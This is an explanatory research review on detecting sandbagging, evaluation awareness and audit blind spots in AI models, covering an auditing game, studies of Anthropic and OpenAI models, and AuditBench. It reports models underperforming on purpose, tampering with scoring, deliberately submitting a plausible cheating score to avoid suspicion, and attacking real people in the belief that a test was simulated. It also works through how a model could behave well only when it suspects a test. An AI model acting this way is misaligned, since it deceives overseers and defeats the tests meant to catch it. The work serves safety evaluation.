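Taylor and colleagues ran a contest to test whether investigators could identify sandbagging models. A *red team* from the AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models. A *blue team* from the Institute had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

The red team chose five tests, which covered general reasoning, programming, expert-level science questions, hacking exercises, and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. A harmless model could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The red team could also train odd habits into any model, as long as the habits didn't affect its scores.

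To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% overall probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%. The referee also had to rate the evidence against every accused model at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training and 80 more for a second phase in which it could train the models. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four, because a real investigator often has only one new model to examine.

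Both sandbaggers started as Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the prompt contained the password. The blue team also had Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. Cedar sandbagged on most of the tests and Oak only on the hacking exercises. (This Cedar is a real model, unlike the invented one in the comparison of auditing skill.) The three harmless models came from other base models. The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

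| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only, with odd habits of speech | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with the same odd habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

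### Phase one

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models, and its report called Cedar, one of the other two, "the only model that should be deployed". Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence against the methods. The blue team probably also exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a win.

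Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The blue team put the probability that Oak was sandbagging at 75% for the hacking exercises, where it was holding back, but at 92% for general reasoning, where it wasn't.

Reading the transcripts misled the blue team most clearly in the case of Baobab, whose wrong answers were genuine mistakes. The team used AI agents to compare each subject's answers with those of the trusted model, and one agent reported strong evidence of sandbagging in Baobab's science answers. It cited impossible arithmetic, such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9, and interpreted Baobab's score of 49.9% as an attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

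Yew was just the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to be more capable, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they suspected it was only pretending to be weak. When a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, investigators have only such prior expectations to go on, and here the expectations were wrong.

Most of the phase-one verdicts rested on prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in the scores. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking exercises. But Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the trusted model did, and irrelevant prompts raised the scores of harmless models as well. Because each harmless model responded to different prompts, the trusted model's gains could not be used to predict how much an honest subject should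 gain.

The blue team had done much better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless models. The harmless models had no distracting habits. The red team had made one of the sandbaggers by training it on the output of a model told to underperform, and some of its mistakes were plainly intentional.

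The best evidence in phase one came from probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many of the tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. Later analysis found that Cedar's scores dropped when it received its password, as expected if the probes were responding to the sandbagging.

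The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, for three reasons. The odd habits of Baobab and Oak, double negatives and repeated answer options, caused false alarms. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations. On Oak the probes didn't work at all, since the readings didn't rise even when the team told Oak to sandbag. The probes were right about Cedar, but the team couldn't distinguish that signal from the false ones.

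### One correct demonstration

In phase two, the blue team trained the subject on a single transcript, repeated many times, of a stronger Claude model solving a test question, then ran the test again. The team hoped one example would be enough to undo sandbagging but too little to teach a harmless model much.

Cedar's scores jumped, with larger gains on the tests where it had held back more, and ended up above the level its password unlocked. The blue team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. It also dropped its accusation against Maple, which brought the number of models classified correctly to two out of five.

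The blue team did not catch Oak's sandbagging because they ran out of time. They hadn't trained any model on a hacking demonstration, and training Oak on general reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking. Cedar's hacking score, by contrast, had risen 17 points after training on a science demonstration. A model that sandbags on one narrow task seems to need training on a demonstration of that task before it shows its full ability. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking demonstration after the game, its hacking score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging.

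But Oak's password raises that score by only 13 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging, and a harmless model can improve in the same way. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it. The trusted model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

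One demonstration was thus enough to remove sandbagging on the task demonstrated, but the size of the improvement didn't reliably show whether the model had been sandbagging. Removal may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into using such training before dangerous-capability tests, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. Outside testers often can't train the model.

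Other kinds of training did worse. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals, but test scores mostly fell. The same method had worked on sandbaggers in earlier studies, where the training examples were often much closer to the tests.

Once they knew the answers, the researchers tried other methods, including adding random noise to the models' weights, which can sometimes disrupt sandbagging and raise the score. On tests where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the score without it, compared with 1.04 times on tests where they performed well. Noise had roughly doubled the score of models that had only been prompted to sandbag.

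The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret, and found features related to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing, so a blue team could easily have accused it of sandbagging too.

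### Concealment without a capability gap

The investigators in this game were researchers with AI tools and access to the subjects' internals, rather than weaker models, and the subjects were open models well below the frontier. The game shows that a subject can evade a capable investigator without being clearly more capable itself, but it doesn't show how much a capability gap would help the subject.

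Cedar succeeded because the red team predicted what the blue team would look at, chose the tests and trained the model accordingly, so the contest was really between two groups of researchers. To do as well alone, an adversarial model would have to make those predictions itself and then carry out the imitation without practice. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom suggest that one lesson may be not to leave a model unsupervised where it can train such policies into its own weights.

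The rules also barred the blue team from working out which model each subject came from, which a developer would normally know. A developer with access to Llama 3.3 70B would have seen at once that Cedar scored far below it. But if a model started to sandbag during its original training, the developer might have no honest version to compare it with.

### How far the results carry over

The red team trained both models to sandbag. A model sandbagging for its own reasons would have to work out when to underperform, on which tests and by how much, and it might do this in its written reasoning, where an investigator could read it. Taylor and colleagues accept that their assumption is probably too pessimistic for present models, and say they had in mind future ones that may not need to reason in writing. Taylor and Bloom add that the result is compatible with the view that reading the chain of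 thought would catch much of today's sandbagging, and point to the trial-game model with the obvious mistakes.

Real sandbagging could also be harder to remove. Training may remove a password lock more easily than a policy that serves the model's own goals, and a model that reasons about its situation might adapt. It could perform well wherever it suspects training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, or it could resist reinforcement learning by exploration hacking, which means avoiding the actions that training would reinforce. The artificial set-up may therefore have made sandbagging look easier to remove than it really is, as well as harder to detect.

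Cooney and colleagues' doubt about models trained to lie also applies to Cedar, because Cedar may have underperformed by reflex without knowing it. However, the probe readings suggest some internal representation of deception. The red team had been preparing another model, Willow, which was more likely to understand itself as a sandbagger. Its transcripts also revealed less than the trial-game model's. Willow wasn't ready in time, and Taylor and Bloom have invited others to experiment with it.

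The sample is small, with ten models and one blue team across the two games. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, which Taylor and Bloom attribute to poor communication between the two halves of the red team. They claim no detection rates, but they think a game like this is useful for finding out how methods fail.

That reply works better for some of the findings than for others. Cedar is enough to show that a sandbagger can get past careful readers of its transcripts, because that claim needs only one example. The claim that a single demonstration restores full performance is general, so two sandbaggers with a common origin support it much less strongly, even though earlier work on password-locked models is consistent with it.

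The tests also had clear right answers. Open-ended research may have no reference answer to train on, and poor work is harder to recognise.

### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

There is much less evidence on whether frontier models sandbag without being trained or told to. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that frontier models could hide their abilities in scenarios built to give them a motive. Taylor and colleagues count this among the skills a sandbagger would need. The 2024 finding doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

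Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the real dangerous-capability tests of Mythos Preview. It took all 403 transcripts from the non-biological tests and a random 597 from biological tests of a version without the usual safety training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each of these 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness and anything else that looked odd. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

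Most of the twenty transcripts had explanations other than sandbagging. In five, Mythos Preview did a task that involved getting another model to explain how to make methamphetamine, submitted a good answer, and only then said it refused to take part. In two, it tampered with the scoring system to make it always return a perfect score. Anthropic classed one transcript as possible sandbagging.

In that case, Mythos Preview had to train a small model on some data and predict results it wasn't supposed to see. It used administrator rights to find the true results and built predictors that cheated, one of which had almost no error. It reasoned that a perfect result would look suspicious if a person checked, and after some wavering it submitted a version with an error of 0.89, which still passed comfortably. Its stated aim was to avoid being suspected of cheating, not to seem less able, so Anthropic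 doesn't regard this as a central example of sandbagging. The company had not seen this pattern in similar tests of earlier Claude models, though it notes that those models may have found fewer chances to cheat.

The case is borderline under the definition used here. The model deliberately scored worse than it could have, to mislead whoever read the result, but the ability it played down was cheating. The case is better evidence that a frontier model will consider how a score looks to an investigator and adjust the score accordingly.

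Finding one case in 1,000 transcripts doesn't establish the true rate, because Sonnet 4.6 could only flag what appeared in the text and nobody read the other 980 or so transcripts by hand. If Mythos Preview had imitated a weaker model as closely as Cedar did, without reasoning about it in writing, this screening would probably have missed it.

In a risk update published the same month, Anthropic explains why it still thinks hidden sandbagging is unlikely. Much of its evidence comes from straightforward tasks such as mathematics problems, where a model would have no obvious reason to prefer a low score. Mythos Preview did somewhat better than its predecessors, in line with the trend, on tests of secretly carrying out a second task, which a misaligned model would have a reason to fail. To fake that result, the model would have had to aim for a score slightly but not suspiciously higher than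 the earlier ones, and Anthropic doubts that it could do this without showing some sign of it in its reasoning.

Two results fitted less well. The older Claude Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview at keeping a password secret over a long conversation and at taking a specified action at a very low rate. Anthropic found ordinary explanations for both. Mythos Preview was worse at resisting one kind of attack on the password, as was Claude Opus 4.5, another older model. In the test of rare actions, the models tended to second-guess themselves when their own procedure called for the action, and Mythos Preview returned to its original plan less often than the older models.

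These explanations are plausible, but the argument depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. In 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the system that scored Mythos Preview access to the model's reasoning, which may have taught the model to write reasoning that earned higher scores. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

The argument is also partly circular, because the evidence that the model can't sandbag skilfully comes from tests on which it might be sandbagging. The mathematics results reduce that problem, but Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging may not need much step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic had not used the method that worked on Cedar, which was to train the model on the secret-task tests. The obvious way to do so, rewarding the model for getting past a monitor, would probably have produced unrealistically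 high scores. The company concluded with moderate confidence, lower than for earlier models, that sandbagging had not undermined its tests.

Anthropic's 2026 risk report gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, even in a test that calls for dishonesty, or it might want to improve its chances of being deployed or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to underperform. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention any discovery of sandbagging.

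The August report also lists widespread sandbagging on safety research as one of eight routes to serious harm, and argues that Anthropic would probably catch it. Responding in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered in time. He is less sure about models that do poor work because they lack motivation. He thinks this already happens to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. Such a model might never decide to hold anything back, so an investigator looking for signs of intent could find none, even though the model could have done better research.

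## Evaluation awareness, or knowing when one is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A subject needs it to hide an ability or an aim at the right times. The argument for a decisive gap starts from evaluation awareness, and a stronger subject would plausibly have more of it. But researchers use the term for several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

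### Four things the term covers

Suppose a coding assistant, while tidying a user's files, finds an administrator's password that an investigator has planted as a test. The assistant may *represent* the situation as a test, meaning that its internal activations show the pattern that usually distinguishes tests from real use. It may *say so* by writing in its reasoning that the password looks planted. It may *act differently* as a result, leaving alone a password it would otherwise have used. And it may do so *to mislead* the investigator into trusting it with real passwords later.

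A model can internally represent that it is being tested without saying so, and even if it says so, it may not change its behaviour. A model that does change its behaviour is adversarial only if it does so to mislead. It might instead take more risks because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt.

| Question about the subject | How investigators measure it | What the measure can miss or confuse |
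|---|---|---|
| Does it represent the situation as a test? | Train a probe on its activations | The probe may respond to the format of the prompt |
| Can it recognise a test when asked? | Ask it, usually afterwards | The question may suggest the idea, and the subject may lie |
| Does it say so unprompted? | Have another model search its reasoning text | Any awareness that the subject doesn't write down |
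| Does it act differently because of it? | Suppress or add the awareness and compare behaviour | The change may affect more than awareness, or remove only part of it |
| Does it do so to mislead? | Infer the motive from its reasoning and from what changed | Honest motives can produce the same change |

A model's reasoning text can suggest that evaluation awareness has fallen when direct questioning suggests that it has risen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 before the newer model's release. When asked after each interaction whether it was being evaluated, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But its reasoning mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus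 4.5.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar drop between two OpenAI models. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or written about them less often.

Probes could settle such cases if investigators had reliable labels to check them against. Researchers usually label a prompt by its source, but the subject may mistake a benchmark question for a student's homework, or a real user's odd request for a test.

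To build a model organism that signals when it believes it is being evaluated, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on invented documents about a family of models that add "§" to their answers in that situation. Further training stopped it from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The resulting model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the sign to only 5.0% of its answers, but this rose to 94.3% when the prompt announced an evaluation.

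The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested ten probes and two other kinds of tool, which translate activations into words. The best of each kind reached a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and on one dataset none did clearly better than chance. The sign is an imperfect label, because the model mostly reacted to exam-like questions and missed other hints of a test, but the tools often failed to detect even this fairly crude recognition.

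### Why the subject doesn't need to be certain

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a test, and a subject flags 95% of tests and 5% of real situations as suspicious. In a million situations, it then flags 950 of the 1,000 tests and 49,950 of the 999,000 real situations. Only about 2% of the flagged situations (950 of 50,900) are tests, so the subject is nearly always wrong when it suspects one.

But if the subject behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it passes 95% of its tests and gives up only 5% of its real opportunities to misbehave. It can find this caution worthwhile even when it thinks a test is very unlikely, so an investigator shouldn't be reassured when a subject mentions the possibility of a test and calls it remote.

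An investigator with many tests will probably catch a subject that passes each one 95% of the time. The subject's chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. For a 90% chance of passing them all, it would have to recognize 99.9% of tests as tests. It can do that by becoming suspicious more easily, but then it will also mistake more real situations for tests.

How many more depends on how well the subject can tell the two apart, which AUROC measures. Assume that its level of suspicion follows a bell curve in tests and another of the same width in real use. Flagging 95% of tests and 5% of real situations then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. At that level of skill, flagging 99.9% of tests means also flagging about 42% of real situations. On the same assumption, this is what a subject gives up if it wants to pass 95% of individual tests:

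| How well the subject separates tests from real use (AUROC) | Real opportunities it gives up |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 90% |
| 0.5 (chance) | 95% |

A subject that is poor at recognising tests has to behave well nearly all the time to avoid being caught, which is much of what its developer wants. This may not be enough if the subject needs only one good opportunity to misbehave in years of work.

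Suspicion can also make a subject behave worse, contrary to what the example assumes. In the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 correctly believed it was being tested, but it wrongly believed its targets were simulated and tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation.

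The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Some of its written suspicion of being tested may therefore have been an excuse for finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

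### Whether larger models recognise tests better

If awareness grew predictably with size, an investigator could estimate how well a larger model would recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports a power law in open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). This means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the measured awareness by the same factor.

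Their measure came from probes. At each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for prompts that suggested a test and for prompts that suggested real use, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They checked how well that direction separated 400 other prompts, half labeled in the dataset as tests and half as real use, and recorded how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

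The law is based on few comparisons within any one family of models. Three of the four families contributed only one or two sizes, so much of the trend comes from comparing different developers' models. Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the Qwen 2.5 models, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected that Qwen models had been trained on test data. They give a total of 15 models but name only ten in the four families, so the total probably includes the Qwen models.

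*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same method on more model sizes per family and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5 the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. With 200 prompts of each kind, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.05 either way, so some of Qwen's variation may be noise, but Gemma's fall is too large to be explained that way.

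Asking the models directly gives different results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work.

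The studies can disagree partly because probing a model and questioning it measure different abilities. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the strongest probe signal in Manek's study, at 0.873, but performed at chance when asked to classify prompts. Searching for the best layer may also slightly favour large models, which have more layers and so more chances of a lucky result.

Models can also recognise a test by its format. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which tests and real requests each appeared in both benchmark style and casual style. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, so it had mostly been recognising benchmark style. An investigator can remove such clues by rewording the test.

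These results don't support a forecast for frontier models, which are far more capable than any model in the three studies. Parameter count is also not the same as capability. If the slope of 0.07 held, a tenfold advantage in size would raise a subject's score from, say, 0.70 to 0.77. To pass 95% of tests, the subject would then have to give up about 73% of its opportunities, down only from 82%.

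### Frontier models in late 2026

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests that many properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected. Developers also report that evaluation awareness is rising.

To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations review each audit transcript. A judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached the scoring threshold, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or whether they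 changed for the better. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

How often a model suspects a test during testing is more informative when compared with how often it does so in real use, because a model that is equally suspicious in both can't use its suspicion to choose when to misbehave. In a November 2026 OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen gave six models a test of whether they respect warnings, and compared it with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The models were therefore more likely to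 suspect a test when they were in one, but they often missed tests and often mistook real use for a test.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick.

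That explanation is plausible but not certain, because nobody assigned the guesses at random. A clearly worded warning may be easier both to identify as the point of the test and to respect. The tests and real cases were also only approximately matched. Even so, the result suggests that a subject that wants to pass a test must not only recognise it but also work out what the investigator hopes to see.

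In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concluded that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help rank them even though its absolute figures were misleading.

### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether awareness causes a change in behaviour, an investigator has to alter only the awareness, for example by editing the model's reasoning text. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this in 2025 with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models they were training to take fewer covert actions, such as lying and secretly breaking rules. The training cut these actions from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases in o3, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought*, but it also made the models mention tests more often. Covert actions increased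 when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that a model from an experimental training run voiced awareness of being tested 20.6% of the time, and that models searched their surroundings for files with names like "grader.py". Training that rewards high scores gives a model a reason to think about who is scoring it, even if it has no long-term aims to hide.

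Editing the text can't remove awareness that the subject never writes down, so researchers also use *steering*, which adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while it runs. In 2025 Tim Tian Hua and colleagues tested steering on a model organism that wrote type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, only when it thought it was being evaluated. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, steering the model towards acting as if it were deployed made it write fewer type hints. Because Hua's team had planted the behaviour, they knew what the model should do when it didn't suspect a test.

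Donnelly and colleagues tried one of the same directions on their own model. It nearly eliminated the "§" sign on the harmful requests, where the sign had already been uncommon. On MMLU, where the format made it clear that this was a test, the sign still appeared on 90.6% of answers. A sentence telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked far better, bringing the rate below 1% on every dataset they tried, although a suspicious model would have no reason to believe that sentence.

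Anthropic has applied steering to a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, inhibiting one direction linked to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's remarks about tests. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with other awareness directions or random ones had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the increase came merely from disturbing the model.

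Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues describe three in their review of earlier work. In one, adding or removing remarks about tests hardly changed the answers of open reasoning models. In another, the effect of steering varied between models in both size and direction. In the third, models that had learned in training how evaluations are designed could score as safer without mentioning evaluations.

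Awareness of being tested changes what some models do, and suppressing it in Opus 4.6 made the audit results worse. These experiments can't show that a model was trying to mislead anyone, since it may behave better in a test because it has learned that tests reward caution. Good results under steering don't prove that the model is safe either, because the steering may have removed only part of the awareness.

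### Writing tests for a stronger reader

A weaker investigator has to write scenarios that a stronger model can't tell from real ones, and the model needs to notice only one mistake to recognize the test. OpenAI observes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

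Many automated audits use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the output of the subject's tools. The AI Security Institute found that the auditor often gave the subject suspiciously convenient tools or produced obviously fake responses. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore built a closer imitation of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by studying the requests that Claude Code sends. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its subjects included a preview of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

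The team summarised tasks from records of the Institute's own use of Claude Code and had Sonnet 4.5 simulate them. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the Opus 4.5 preview did best, at 62%. AUROC is the probability of picking the test out of a random pair, so the preview's AUROC was 0.62. To pass 95% of such tests with that accuracy, it would have to give up about 89% of its real opportunities.

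On ordinary tasks, a slightly weaker model writing the simulation came close to fooling a stronger model reading it. But when the scenarios offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested found them more test-like than real use, although the simulation was just as good. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a badly faked tool response, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation reduces only the first kind, because few real users give a model a chance to sabotage safety research.

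A more capable writer wouldn't remove that clue either, so the capability gap doesn't cause this part of the problem. The problem may shrink as such work becomes ordinary. OpenAI's models already do internal research with substantial access to tools, computing power and infrastructure, so a subject has less reason to find a similar scenario strange.

A weak auditor could also misjudge whether it has avoided suspicion. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the subject voices suspicion and try another approach. In the new conversation, the subject may suspect nothing, or it may be suspicious without the auditor noticing. Souly and colleagues expect this unnoticed suspicion to be a minor effect with current models, because the auditors don't search very hard. The risk would be greater with an auditor that searched harder and a subject that hid its suspicions better.

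Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audit scenarios more realistic, and Dish, an add-on to version 3.0, runs the audit with a real coding agent's system prompt and tools. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combined Dish with repeated criticism and revision of the auditor's output. The combination tripled the *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge model finds the audit more realistic than a real transcript, and the model being tested made substantially fewer unprompted remarks about tests. More rounds of revision helped further, so an investigator can use more computing time to make up for some lack of skill.

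In a separate project under Anthropic's fellows programme, researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use in looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference. But the subjects cheated about as often as before. Awareness may have little effect on this kind of cheating, or the scenarios may still have been too recognisable as tests to change the subjects' behaviour.

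The realism win rate depends on the judge. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. Win rates also implied more realism than the same judges' scores for individual transcripts, by 4 to 7 percentage points with Opus 4.5 as judge and 28 to 45 points with Sonnet 4.5. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, but a weaker investigator that relies on its own realism judgements could easily overrate its work.

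Another approach uses real conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI removes identifying details from the conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point as the original model. In agentic tasks, the new model may take steps the original didn't, so another language model simulates the responses of its tools, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded responses. The weaker model now has to write only these simulated responses. They can still contradict each other, and OpenAI warns that such inconsistencies can reveal the simulation. Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the temptations that an investigator most wants to test.

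An experiment could isolate the effect of the gap by varying the strength of both the auditors and the subjects. Each auditor would write scenarios from the same real material, and each subject would try to tell them from real use. If strong subjects recognised nearly everything that weak auditors wrote, however much material and computing time the auditors had, the first premise of the argument for a decisive gap would look sound. Souly and colleagues varied the subjects but used only one auditor, which was only slightly weaker than the strongest subject, and the Petri studies mostly compare methods.

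Even that experiment would measure only whether a model recognizes a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that if models often know they are being audited and can then strategically conceal misalignment, developers shouldn't expect an audit to catch a misaligned model. It suggests measuring the skills a model would need to evade detection, including how well it can notice oversight and work out what the monitor looks for. A high score would be a good reason to distrust the audit, but a model concealing misalignment could deliberately score low.

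## Blind spots, or what a weaker investigator fails to find

An investigator may miss the behaviour it is looking for even when a realistic test brings it out. A *blind spot* is something true of the subject that the investigator would miss even with the evidence within reach. (An investigator that sees a flaw and chooses not to report it is colluding, which is a different problem.) Blind spots matter to the argument for a decisive gap because a subject can benefit from them without deceiving the investigator.

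### Four ways to miss something

If a subject writes financial forecasts that quietly favour one shipping company, the investigator may not understand the statistics well enough to see the bias. It may follow every step but never compare how the subject treats different companies. It may overrate the same company itself, because both models learned from the same flattering news coverage. Or the subject may decide on a favourable forecast without writing anything down, and then write out only ordinary-looking arithmetic.

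| What goes wrong | Does it need an adversarial subject? | Does it grow with the capability gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator can't understand the evidence | No, an honest expert can be just as hard to follow | Yes, directly |
| The investigator never forms the right hypothesis | No, though a subject could make it worse by laying false trails | Probably, but method and tools matter a great deal |
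| The investigator shares the subject's errors | No | Not necessarily, since two strong models may share more errors than a strong and a weak one |
| The subject never wrote the evidence down | No, some models simply write little | It grows with the subject's ability, whatever the investigator's |

Unwritten reasoning only loosely fits the definition of a blind spot, because only an investigator who can read the subject's internals can get the evidence. An adversarial subject could exploit all four blind spots.

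### AuditBench in full

*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, gives the most detailed measurements of investigators failing to form the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each subject to play PRISM-4, an invented model from an invented company. Some of the 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in special circumstances. For example, one subject gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

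Some subjects learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned it from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Every subject then received either weaker or stronger training against confession. In the weaker version, the subject imitated answers from which another model had removed every admission. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions. This produced four groups of 14 subjects.

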